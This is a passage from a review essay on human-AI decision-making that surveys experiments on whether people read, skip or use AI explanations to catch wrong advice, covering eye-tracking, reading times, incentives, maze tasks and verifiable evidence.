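| On the AI screen as a whole | 704 (95% interval 593 to 814) | 962 (861 to 1,063) |
| On the explanations | 75 (59 to 90) | 94 (77 to 111) |

Physicians made 37% more fixations on the screen when the advice was unsafe ($p = 0.002$). Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of that increase to the recommendation. Fixations on the explanations rose by about a quarter, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers calculated that the study had too few physicians to detect one. The data therefore don't show that physicians ignored the explanations when the advice was unsafe. Physicians also didn't look back more at the chart or the monitor to work out what was wrong.

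The physicians may not have needed to read the explanations. Each had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so an extreme recommendation would have looked wrong as soon as they compared it with their own. The explanations also couldn't have helped them much in telling good advice from bad, because the researchers used the same four in the safe and unsafe versions of each patient's case. The experiment didn't test whether an explanation that exposed the error would have attracted more attention or led physicians to stop more unsafe doses.

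The physicians did look at the explanations. They spent between 3.3 and 6.1 times as much of their gaze on them as chance would predict, given the size of each panel. But the conditions were favourable, with a large screen, no time pressure, and few of the competing demands that produce complacency on a real ward.

#### What gaze can show

Someone whose eyes never rest on a paragraph almost certainly hasn't read it, but looking at it doesn't show that they understood it. They may have been confused or thinking about something else, or the text may simply have been long. The explanation by past training cases, one of the wordier ones, drew the most gaze for its size, at 6.1 times chance. Yet physicians rated its usefulness at only 1.4 out of 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations in general. Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation for any of the four types between how useful physicians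 said an explanation was and how much they looked at it.

A short look may be enough, since a specialist might need only a second to see that one of the five influential facts makes no medical sense. Measuring concentration could in principle help distinguish a quick but careful look from a careless one. People tend to blink less when they concentrate, and the physicians blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's output, compared with 12 while looking at the chart, the monitor and the patient. They may therefore have studied the AI's output less intently. But they blinked least while looking at the paper chart, so the kind of material may explain part of the difference.

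### Reading times and a hidden instruction

Decision times are a cruder measure than gaze but much easier to collect. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare ways of presenting an explanation, and had assumed that participants would read them all. They analysed the answers of 283 people in an online experiment. Each participant saw the records of 15 university students, including details such as grades and debts, and predicted who would drop out, once before seeing the AI's prediction and again afterwards. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw how much each detail had counted towards it, shown as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or text. The AI was correct about 73% of the time.

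In a study by Spillner and colleagues, half of the final decisions took less than six seconds, and in 45% of cases participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. As a test, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Among participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction.

Participants were probably less careless than that figure suggests. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where every participant who saw it had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on. A few may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

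Participants read at least part of many explanations. Compared with people who saw no explanation, they took 1.9 times as long over the final answer with highlighting, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. The text should not have slowed them down so much if they had ignored it completely. The comparison is rough because the researchers tested the text and the bar chart in a second round, with a different AI model.

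Extra reading time did not make people much better at judging the advice. Text and bar charts made participants more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it differed from their own. But among those who saw text and had no experience with AI, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and 73.3% switched when it was wrong. People with AI experience were more selective, with 51.1% switching when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

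Participants' final answers were right 75.1% of the time when they took less than two seconds and 66.8% when they took more than twenty. People are likely to spend longer on hard cases, so this doesn't mean that deciding quickly helped. But it suggests that a glance was often enough for easy cases.

#### When the AI agrees

When the AI agreed with a participant's first answer, they spent 54% as long on the final answer as when it disagreed. The difference was similar for every type of explanation and also appeared when there was no explanation, so part of it must come from having less to decide rather than from reading less.

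The physicians followed the same pattern, looking longer at advice that was far from normal practice. TUN's *When Do We Want AI to Explain Itself?*, a news article on an experiment with a fictitious dating site, likewise reports that people's wish for an explanation depended on whether the AI had met, exceeded or fallen short of their expectations.

Reading explanations only when the AI's answer is surprising saves effort, but it makes people unlikely to catch mistakes they share with the AI, because agreement gives them little reason to look. The accuracy and switching rates that Spillner and colleagues report imply that both the person and the AI were wrong in roughly one case in ten, which would account for more than a third of all wrong final answers. An explanation might have exposed some of those errors, but participants abandoned an answer that matched the AI's in only 0.68% of cases.

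#### Could skipping explain the small average effect?

If many people skip explanations, experiments will underestimate how much explanations help those who read them. Suppose a share $s$ of participants read the explanation and gain $g_{\text{read}}$ on average, while the rest gain nothing. The average gain across everybody is then

$$g = s \times g_{\text{read}}$$

Haag's meta-analysis found that explained advice produced an average gain of 0.09 standard deviations over advice alone. If half the participants read the explanations, the gain among readers would be 0.18, which is still small. Readers could have gained 0.52, the gain from explained advice over no help at all, only if about one participant in six read the explanations. The hidden test might suggest a share that low, but the reading times suggest that more people read at least something. So skipping probably explains part of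 the disappointing average, but not most of it.

### Choosing not to open an explanation

In the experiments described so far, the explanation appeared whether or not people wanted it. In many real programs, users must click to see an explanation, and in some human-factors experiments, operators select which transparency information to display. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) studied whether people choose to see explanations, in an experiment where their decisions could affect real loans of $10,000.

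Online participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and considered two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classified one as low risk and the other as high risk. The preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), described a sample of 2,500 people, split equally between two payment schemes. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, one group received a fixed bonus of $0.50 and the other received $1.00 if the loan was repaid. The second group therefore had a financial reason to follow the AI and favour the safer borrower.

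About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation and about 55% declined it, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. People whose bonus depended on repayment were keener to see the prediction than people on a fixed bonus, but more likely to decline the explanation. Altiorem reports that they declined it more often by 8.8 percentage points, a relative increase of 19.5%, which implies that roughly 54% of them declined, compared with 45% of people on a fixed bonus. Both rates are below the overall 55%, perhaps because they cover only some versions of the experiment.

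Chan suspected that people avoided the explanation so that they could follow the AI with a clear conscience, and still hope to collect the bonus, without learning that it had marked a borrower down for being a woman or not being White. To test this, the experiment varied what participants expected the explanation to contain. The difference between the two pay groups was clearest when participants were told that the explanation might involve race and gender. It was weaker when the explanation was described as purely financial, and it almost vanished when the borrowers' race and gender were replaced with an irrelevant detail, which in the registered plan was whether their phone number was odd or even.

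The content of the explanation did affect decisions when people saw it. According to Altiorem, learning that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk score made participants 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. This relative increase of 40.6% implies that the share rose from about 18% to about 26%. The result held after controlling for how accurate participants thought the AI was, which suggests that they objected to the discrimination and had not simply lost confidence in the predictions. Other participants could pay to reduce the bonuses of people who had followed the biased advice, and they imposed 51% larger penalties on those who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

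Wilful ignorance explains the difference between the two pay groups, but not why so many people on a fixed bonus also declined the explanation. They had no money to gain by avoiding it. Some may not have wanted to make the effort of reading it, and others may not have seen how it would help.

A second experiment looked at that last possibility. Its registered plan, *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), distinguished three reasons to pay for an explanation: curiosity, a sense of control, and the chance to combine it with something one already knows. Participants had to predict whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. The AI had labelled the borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then received free private information that the borrower had spent those two years studying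 full time for a professional certificate.

That information should have made the explanation more valuable, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the employment gap is the reason for half of all high-risk labels, and that borrowers with such a label repay 40% of the time whatever the reason for it. A participant should then always predict default, and will be right 60% of the time with or without the explanation. Now suppose that borrowers whose label is due to a gap spent studying repay 90% of the time. The average repayment rate rises to 65%, so a participant without the explanation should always predict repayment, and will be right 65% of the time. With the explanation, they can predict repayment when the gap is the reason and default when it isn't. They will be right 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, which averages 75%, ten points more than without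 the explanation.

After receiving the private information, participants were instead willing to pay 25.6% less for the explanation, the Harvard Business School AI Institute reports. They seem to have treated the new information as a substitute for the explanation, without seeing that they needed both. When the experiment guided them through the reasoning, they were willing to pay 23.7% more.

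## Why do people choose not to think an explanation through?

Researchers have offered two accounts of why people skip explanations or only glance at them. In the first, which Buçinca and colleagues favour, people rely on intuition by default. Judging each explanation takes effort, so they form a general rule about when to follow the system, and they may even take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. In the second, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is at least partly such a strategic choice, though people may make it unconsciously.

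Both accounts assume that people dislike mental effort, and there is plenty of evidence that they do. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a 2025 news article in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

The accounts differ on what would change people's behaviour. If people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit, they should check more when they are paid more for right answers or when explanations are easier to check. If they follow a habit, those changes should do little, and the interface would have to interrupt the habit, which is the idea behind cognitive forcing.

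In practice, following a general rule is hard to separate from saving effort, because a rule can be a sensible way to do so. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people watched videos of blood vessels, judged whether the flow had stalled, and then described how they had used an AI's recommendations. The most common rule was to follow the AI when unsure. Ten people used the AI to verify their own answer, or went back to the video when it disagreed. Six ignored the AI, and four of them became less accurate. Rechecking the video only after a disagreement is a general rule, but it also directs effort to the cases where a mistake is more likely.

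### When checking is worth the effort

A small model makes the second account more precise. It is only an illustration, with invented figures. Suppose a right answer is worth $b$ to a person, the system's advice is right with probability $p$, and a person who checks the advice ends up right with probability $q$. Following the advice unchecked is worth $pb$ on average. Checking is worth $qb - c$, where $c$ is the effort it takes, in the same units as $b$. So checking pays when

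$$b(q - p) > c$$

Suppose a right answer is worth $1, and a check catches nine errors in ten and never leads anyone to reject good advice. With an aid that is right 80% of the time ($p = 0.80$), checking raises accuracy to 98%, a gain of 18 cents per case. With an aid that is right 98% of the time ($p = 0.98$), checking raises accuracy to 99.8%, a gain of 1.8 cents. If a check takes 5 cents' worth of effort, it is worthwhile only with the first aid. Someone who checks everything would look at about 6 recommendations for each error they catch with the first aid, and about 56 with the second.

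Real checks also produce false alarms. If checking leads people to reject 2% of the good advice, the gain with the first aid falls only from 18 cents to 16.4 cents. With the second aid, the gain becomes a small loss because false alarms slightly outnumber the errors caught, so checking would lower accuracy even if it took no effort. An operator who gradually stops checking a very reliable aid therefore isn't necessarily making a mistake, although the rare error will get through.

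An explanation can make people more likely to check by lowering $c$ or raising $q$. But people act on their own estimate of $p$, and an explanation that makes the system seem more competent may raise that estimate and make them less likely to check.

Survey comments in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) are consistent with this account. One respondent often checked the links an AI provided when using the information for a consequential task, where $b$ is large. Another complained about $c$, saying that having to check the results "seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

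The person who decides whether to think an explanation through may not be the one who suffers from an error. A loan officer who skips a check saves a minute, but a wrong refusal mostly harms the applicant. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) develops a more general model in which people choose how much costly information to gather after receiving AI advice, and it evaluates the advice only by the quality of the final decision. The paper proves that, for a broad class of information costs, advice cannot lower the average quality of decisions when there are just two possible states of the world, such as a borrower who will repay or one who won't.

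The car-price experiment described earlier also had only two possible answers, yet the advice did more harm than good. The most likely explanation is that participants misjudged $p$, since they got no feedback to correct their estimates.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the second account in five studies with 731 online participants. Participants solved mazes by choosing the true exit from four possible ones, with help from a simulated AI. The AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot tests. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50.

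Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the path to that exit on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could catch the error without solving the maze. Participants were told whether their answers were right during practice but not during the test.

In the first study, with 340 people, highlighted paths reduced overreliance in the hard mazes. They made no clear difference in the easy mazes, as the researchers had predicted, but also none in the medium mazes, where they had predicted a reduction:

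| Mazes | Predicted effect of the path on overreliance | Estimated reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | None | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium | Reduction | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard | Reduction | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

The estimates are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the medium mazes were not hard enough for the path to save much effort. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the theory doesn't specify how hard a task has to be. The intervals for medium and hard mazes also overlap a good deal, so the path may have helped in both.

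The team had already tried to test similar predictions with questions about Wikipedia passages, which were one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard one. They stopped two preregistered studies early because there did not seem to be a large effect, and they did not report the figures. They think the longer passages added little effort, since many participants said they had skimmed or searched the text. This is a reasonable guess, but the first tests still did not support the theory.

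The next two studies changed how hard the explanation was to use. Some participants saw the path as a written list of steps ("left, up, right"), which they had to match to the maze. In both medium and hard mazes, they accepted more wrong advice than people who saw the highlighted path, and did about as badly as people who saw no explanation. In a small exploratory test with hard mazes, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. However, the color change nearly tells people that the advice is wrong, and a system that could reliably mark its own mistakes would have little need for a person to check it.

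In the fourth study, each of 114 people did some hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. They accepted wrong advice less often when the bonus was higher, and highlighted paths again reduced overreliance.

The last study, with 76 people, used a method called cognitive effort discounting to measure how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Participants could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or 50 for doing it with an explanation as well. The offer with an explanation fell each time they chose it and rose each time they refused it. After five choices, the gap between the final offer and 100 credits measured how much they valued the explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written explanation. These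 differences were worth less than two cents.

People valued the highlighted path in medium mazes, even though the first study had found no clear reduction in overreliance there. They may have liked it because it saved them work, whether or not it helped them catch errors. People can also misjudge an explanation's value. In Chan's loan experiment, they offered less for an explanation when new information had made it more useful.

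### Raising the stakes

If people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, they should check more when more depends on the answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. These participants asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions and were right 16% of the time, while people with no money at stake asked for it on 5.3 and were right 11% of the time. People without access to the AI were right 27% or 28% of the time, so the payments reversed only about a third of the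 loss of accuracy.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning questions whose obvious answer is often wrong, and secretly set a chatbot to answer some of them incorrectly. Paying a bonus for right answers and giving immediate feedback raised the share of wrong chatbot answers that people overrode from 20.0% to 42.3%. The feedback also showed people that the chatbot made mistakes, so the increase can't be attributed to the money alone.

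In another of their studies, a 30-second limit on each question should have made careful thought harder. Yet people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). This fits the second account less well, though the limit also left people less time to use the chatbot.

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026; first posted in 2025) found that higher stakes made overreliance worse. Online, 52 participants looked at images of imaginary creatures and decided which had an invented bone disease. They judged 40 images alone, then again with advice, but no explanations, from an AI that was right on 28 of them. For the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening and a £4.50 bonus was at risk if accuracy fell below 90%. For the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and a £1.50 bonus was at risk below 75%. With the AI's help, the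 high-stakes group took longer to decide than the low-stakes group, but accepted more wrong advice and were no more accurate.

Under the model, a larger $b$ makes checking worthwhile only if checking makes people more accurate than the AI's advice, which may be why the extra effort didn't help. In the mazes, participants could check the advice by tracing the path and finding the wall. Johnson suggests that the creatures were too complex for people to be sure of their own diagnoses, and that under pressure people deferred to the AI. That would also explain why overreliance rose, which the model alone doesn't explain.

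The evidence is thin, with only 24 people in one group and 28 in the other. Both groups rated the task about equally important, so the stakes may not have felt very different. The bonus also depended on accuracy over the whole task, not on each decision. At low stakes, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI was wrong. At high stakes, taking longer made almost no difference. These estimates suggest a weaker conclusion than the one in Johnson's abstract, which is that participants deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took.

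#### How far do mazes and small payments generalise?

Mazes are an unusually good setting for explanations. A highlighted path is a complete argument for the suggested exit, and anyone can check it without special knowledge. A SHAP chart for a loan applicant can't be checked this way, and whether people can check an explanation at all matters as much as how much effort it takes. Vasconcelos and colleagues also made sure that every explanation was accurate, and some participants found the mazes fun.

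The payments are just as hard to compare with incentives at work. The higher bonus was fifty times the lower one, and few employees ever see their reward for getting a case right change that much. A doctor has stronger reasons to be careful than a 50-cent bonus, but also less time. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time for feature-based explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. In the model's terms, they wanted a figure for $p$ that they could trust, so that they wouldn't have to check every case.

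The simulated AI was also wrong on one maze in five. Many aids in everyday use make far fewer mistakes, so people have less reason to check each recommendation. The effects seen in the maze task probably go in the same direction in other tasks where people can check an answer, but their size may differ. In pilot tests of the maze task, even small changes, such as adding a progress bar or giving the AI a name, affected the results.

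### Are there really two kinds of thinking?

The first account draws on dual-process theory, which many psychologists dispute. Evans and Stanovich (2013) begin their defence of the theory by quoting critics, one of whom argues that the evidence for two systems is equally consistent with a single system. Others think that fast and slow thinking differ only in degree, for instance in how much they use working memory, according to *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*.

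Another objection is that the features assigned to each system don't always occur together. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, though the right answer is 5. The psychologists Melnikoff and Bargh, quoted in the forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, point out that people can't stop this wrong answer from coming to mind, which is typical of System 1. But it comes to mind only when they are trying to solve the problem, and intention is supposed to be a feature of System 2.

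Defenders reply that these critics lump many theories together. A letter printed alongside *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) adds that current research on the theory no longer depends on the list of features the critics attack.

The first account doesn't require the mind to have two separate systems. People may put little thought into explanations either way, and there is independent evidence that they do. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), for example, people who saw recommendations with explanations made better decisions but learned nothing about the task, which suggests they had not thought much about what they read.

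The dispute does undermine the assumption that slower thinking would expose bad advice. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* describes experiments in which people give a quick answer and then can reconsider it. Most of those who end up with the analytical answer gave it the first time, and time pressure makes such answers only slightly less common. If the same holds for AI advice, many people who reject a bad recommendation will do so immediately, and many who accept it would still accept it after thinking longer.

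Expert intuition is the clearest case of fast judgement that can catch errors. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its patterns. Intensive-care physicians meet both conditions to some degree, which may be why most of those in the simulated-ward experiment rejected extreme doses. But people may have poor intuitions about a new AI's mistakes if those mistakes are rare and nobody points them out.

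### How intuition leads people to override advice

For *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues (not the team behind the SAT model) listened to 26 people think aloud as they used AI advice. Most of the participants had graduate degrees and experience with machine learning. Half used census data to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Everyone judged 16 cases alone and then again with the AI, which was right on ten of them. They saw feature attributions produced with LIME for half of the cases, and for the rest they saw two similar cases with the AI's prediction and the true outcome for each.

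Participants gave three main reasons for overriding the AI. Some had a strong intuition about the answer. One was sure that truck drivers who haul private goods earn good money, and ignored the AI's prediction that a particular driver did not. Others had an intuition about a particular feature, and doubted the advice because they thought the explanation gave that feature the wrong weight, for instance too little weight to age. Participants also overrode the AI when something suggested it was unreliable on the case at hand, most often that it had been wrong about both of the similar cases.

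| Task | Alone | With feature attributions | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People who saw similar cases did better than they or the AI did alone. The AI alone was right 62.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this display left people freer to form their own view first. By contrast, one participant who saw highlighted text described scanning the coloured words instead of reading the biography. But the similar cases also gave people new evidence, because they included true outcomes. Copying the outcome of the nearest case would have been right 60% to 63% of the time. The accuracy figures are only suggestive, because each task had just 13 people and no group saw the advice alone.

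Participants' comments are more informative and support parts of both accounts. When they had a strong intuition and the AI agreed, they decided quickly, sometimes without looking at the explanation. When their intuition was weak, they studied the explanation more closely, as expected if people put effort where it is most useful. But if they found nothing wrong with the explanation, or couldn't understand it, they tended to accept the advice.

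Some participants gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one after seeing feature attributions. This happened eight times in the income task. In five of those cases, the participant admitted to having only a weak intuition, and in the other three, the participant agreed with the explanation after considering only some of the features. It happened ten times in the profession task, and in four of those cases the participant disagreed with the explanation but followed the AI's advice anyway. These four participants had thought about the explanation, but they seem to have lacked enough confidence in their own answer to act on their objections.

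## When does an explanation let someone check the advice?

Even people who are willing to think about an explanation can't use it to check the advice unless it contains information that helps them judge whether the advice is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that most explanations don't, which would explain why adding them to advice helps only a little on average.

They claim that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the advice is correct. They also claim that most explanations instead describe how the system arrived at its advice, and that for many tasks no explanation makes the advice easy to check. If all three claims are true, a person and a system will rarely do better together than the better of the two alone, however good the explanations are.

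### A maze path and a list of weights

The highlighted paths in the maze experiments let people check the system's answer. A person can accept the answer if the path crosses no walls, and solve the maze themselves if it does. This can make them more accurate than either they or the system would be alone, even if the system is less accurate than they are.

Fok and Weld compare the path through a maze to what computer scientists call a certificate. Finding out whether three colours are enough for a network, so that no two linked points match, can take a search that grows exponentially with its size. But anyone can check a finished colouring link by link. The comparison is loose because computers solve mazes quickly, but people also find checking a path much easier than finding one.

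A list of feature weights doesn't let a loan officer check a model's prediction. Suppose the list shows that a low bank balance pushed the model towards predicting default. The officer now knows what influenced the prediction, but not whether the borrower will repay, because the weights add no facts about the borrower beyond those in the application.

The officer can still compare the weights with their own idea of what matters. Occasionally this exposes an obvious fault, such as when a lung cancer model highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why it seldom helps. A model can be wrong for a reason that looks sensible. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices this may reject a correct answer. Even if they avoid that mistake, they have to work out the case from scratch.

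The same explanation format, such as highlighted text, can let people check the advice in one task but not in another. If a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader can't tell from the highlight whether the reviewer went on to call the film terrible.

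Verification is also a matter of degree. A path that covers 90% of the route would still save most of the work. If a path crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have a solution. A path to one exit is little help in deciding which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest path to each exit would be enough, though the user would have to trust that each path is the shortest.

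In support of their argument, they list 29 tasks from published experiments:

| | Tasks | Person and AI together beat either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allows verification | 5 | 5 |
| Explanation does not | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people did the same with only the AI's advice and its confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, already knowing the studies' results. Some of their classifications are debatable. For instance, they count a written rationale as allowing verification for trivia questions but not for logic questions, where a reader could in principle check each step.

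### When there is no answer to check

Loan defaults are hard to verify for another reason, which is that the answer doesn't exist yet. Two borrowers with identical applications may get the same prediction, and one may repay while the other loses a job and defaults. If borrowers with details $x$ repay with probability $\pi(x)$, the highest average accuracy anyone can reach from those details is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(\pi(x),\, 1-\pi(x))\bigr]$$

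Suppose half the applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 60% chance. The best policy is to predict repayment for everyone, which is right 75% of the time. An explanation might help a loan officer reach 75%, but it can't help them do better unless they know something that isn't in the application. If the model is 75% accurate, an officer without that extra knowledge gains nothing by checking its predictions, even if checking takes no effort.

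Fok and Weld find a parallel in research on groups. On puzzles and mathematical problems, a group often needs only one member with the right answer, because that member can demonstrate to the others that it is correct. Such a demonstration requires a shared system of rules, enough information, and listeners who can recognise a correct solution. Fok and Weld class loan decisions and predictions of reoffending as judgements, for which there may be no such demonstration.

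#### Judging reliance by outcome or by strategy

The usual definition of appropriate reliance is also a problem when outcomes are uncertain. Fok and Weld call it outcome-graded because it depends on whether the advice turns out to be right. Suppose 100 applicants have identical loan applications, 90 of them will repay, and the AI recommends approving them all. Under this definition, an officer who follows the advice overrelies on the AI ten times, even though the officer had no way to identify the ten borrowers who wouldn't repay.

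Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which counts reliance as appropriate when a person accepts advice they can expect to be better than their own judgement and rejects it otherwise. By this standard, the officer makes no errors of reliance. Neither does an unsure person who is right 60% of the time and defers to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even when the system is wrong.

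Outcome-graded reliance also doesn't account for what people do after rejecting advice. In another of their examples, an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes is right 10% of the time, and its explanations let people tell perfectly when it is right. With its help, Avery's accuracy rises from 80% to 82% ($0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8$) and Blake's from 50% to 55%. Both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance, even though Avery is far more accurate.

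A person can use several kinds of information to decide whether to follow a system's advice. If they know only their own average accuracy and the system's, they should always follow the more accurate of the two, so they can't do better than it. They can do better if they know when the system tends to fail, as photographers do when they override automatic exposure in snow, or which kinds of recommendation are more dependable. In Fok and Weld's view, an explanation rarely adds to this information unless it lets the person verify the advice.

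Grading people's reliance on advice by their strategy is fairer to them than grading it by outcome, but it is harder to measure because researchers have to estimate how accurate the person and the system would each be on each kind of case. A strategy also doesn't guarantee good results, since people may misjudge their own accuracy or the system's. The experiments below all had fixed reference answers, so researchers could grade decisions by outcome.

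### Checking claims against evidence

If Fok and Weld are right, people should benefit more from seeing the evidence behind an answer than from reading an account of how the system reached it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) gave 208 online participants eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as its construction used. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict and how certain the AI was, and could open two documents the verdict was based on. They then chose to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was right on four of the eight claims.

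One group also saw a narrative explanation of the verdict, and a second saw a narrative explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. A third saw only a restatement of the verdict and the certainty score.

| | Verdict explained | Certainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
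| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Appropriate reliance overall | 68.3% | 69.6% | 68.7% |

Participants with an explanation were less likely to open all the evidence, perhaps because the explanations quoted parts of it. But only three of the 208 never opened any. In earlier studies with links to outside websites, 10% to 28% of people clicked them. Here the documents opened inside the task, which probably made checking easier.

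The explanations had no clear effect on reliance. The last row of the table, which averages the share of right verdicts that participants used and the share of wrong verdicts they declined, is almost the same for all three groups. The experiment didn't measure whether participants would have reached the right verdict themselves, because those who chose more research never did any.

The experiment can't show how much the evidence helped, because every group had access to it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reports a further analysis of the same data, in which participants used the AI's verdict in 50% of the decisions for which they said they had relied on the evidence, and in 64% of the others. But people who already doubted a verdict may have been more likely to turn to the evidence, and the figures don't separate right verdicts from wrong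 ones.

#### Passages or an explanation

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) varied what people could use to check an AI's answers. The 162 online participants judged whether the AI had correctly extracted details, such as the location of a study, from three articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation from a language model, without the article.

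The researchers reported accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted. Together these imply how many errors people caught. If a share $p$ of the answers is right, the share of wrong answers that people reject is

$$r = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{acceptance}}{2(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.7$, this gives the approximate figures in the last two rows:

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
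|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance ($p = 0.08$), but the difference in errors caught is large. People who saw the explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but they also rejected almost no right ones, which offset most of the effect on accuracy. People who saw the passages could compare the answer with part of the original text, while those who saw the explanation had only another AI's opinion.

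This supports Fok and Weld, but the comparison somewhat disadvantaged explanations. The researchers prompted the language model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, and told participants that a different AI would check the answer. An explanation that quoted the evidence without taking a side might have done less harm. People who saw the passages wrongly rejected about one in six right answers, possibly because the relevant text was missing.

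#### Written solutions to mathematical problems

A worked solution should be one of the easier explanations to check, because a reader can test whether each step follows. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge a language model's answers to competition problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning, a difference of about four judgements out of 152 in each condition. They could already check most of the answers themselves, so the written reasoning could add little.

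Zhu and colleagues then tested many more explanations, using other language models as judges. Their measure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that are easy and hard to judge without an explanation, so a judge that accepts everything scores 0.5. Errors were easier to catch when the explanations included new information, such as inconsistencies with other solutions to the same problem or the results of an external fact-check. Rewording the explanations or adding statements of confidence didn't help.

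### Pointing doctors back to the X-ray

In medicine, the evidence is often already on the screen, and an explanation can direct people to the part that matters. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 medical students and doctors. Each participant judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They received advice that was right for 18 of the X-rays.

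Half of the participants could open a card that named a region to inspect and signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs. The card contained no heat map, confidence score or further diagnosis. It therefore gave a good deal of information about how to check the AI's advice, but little about how the AI had reached it. The other participants had no card.

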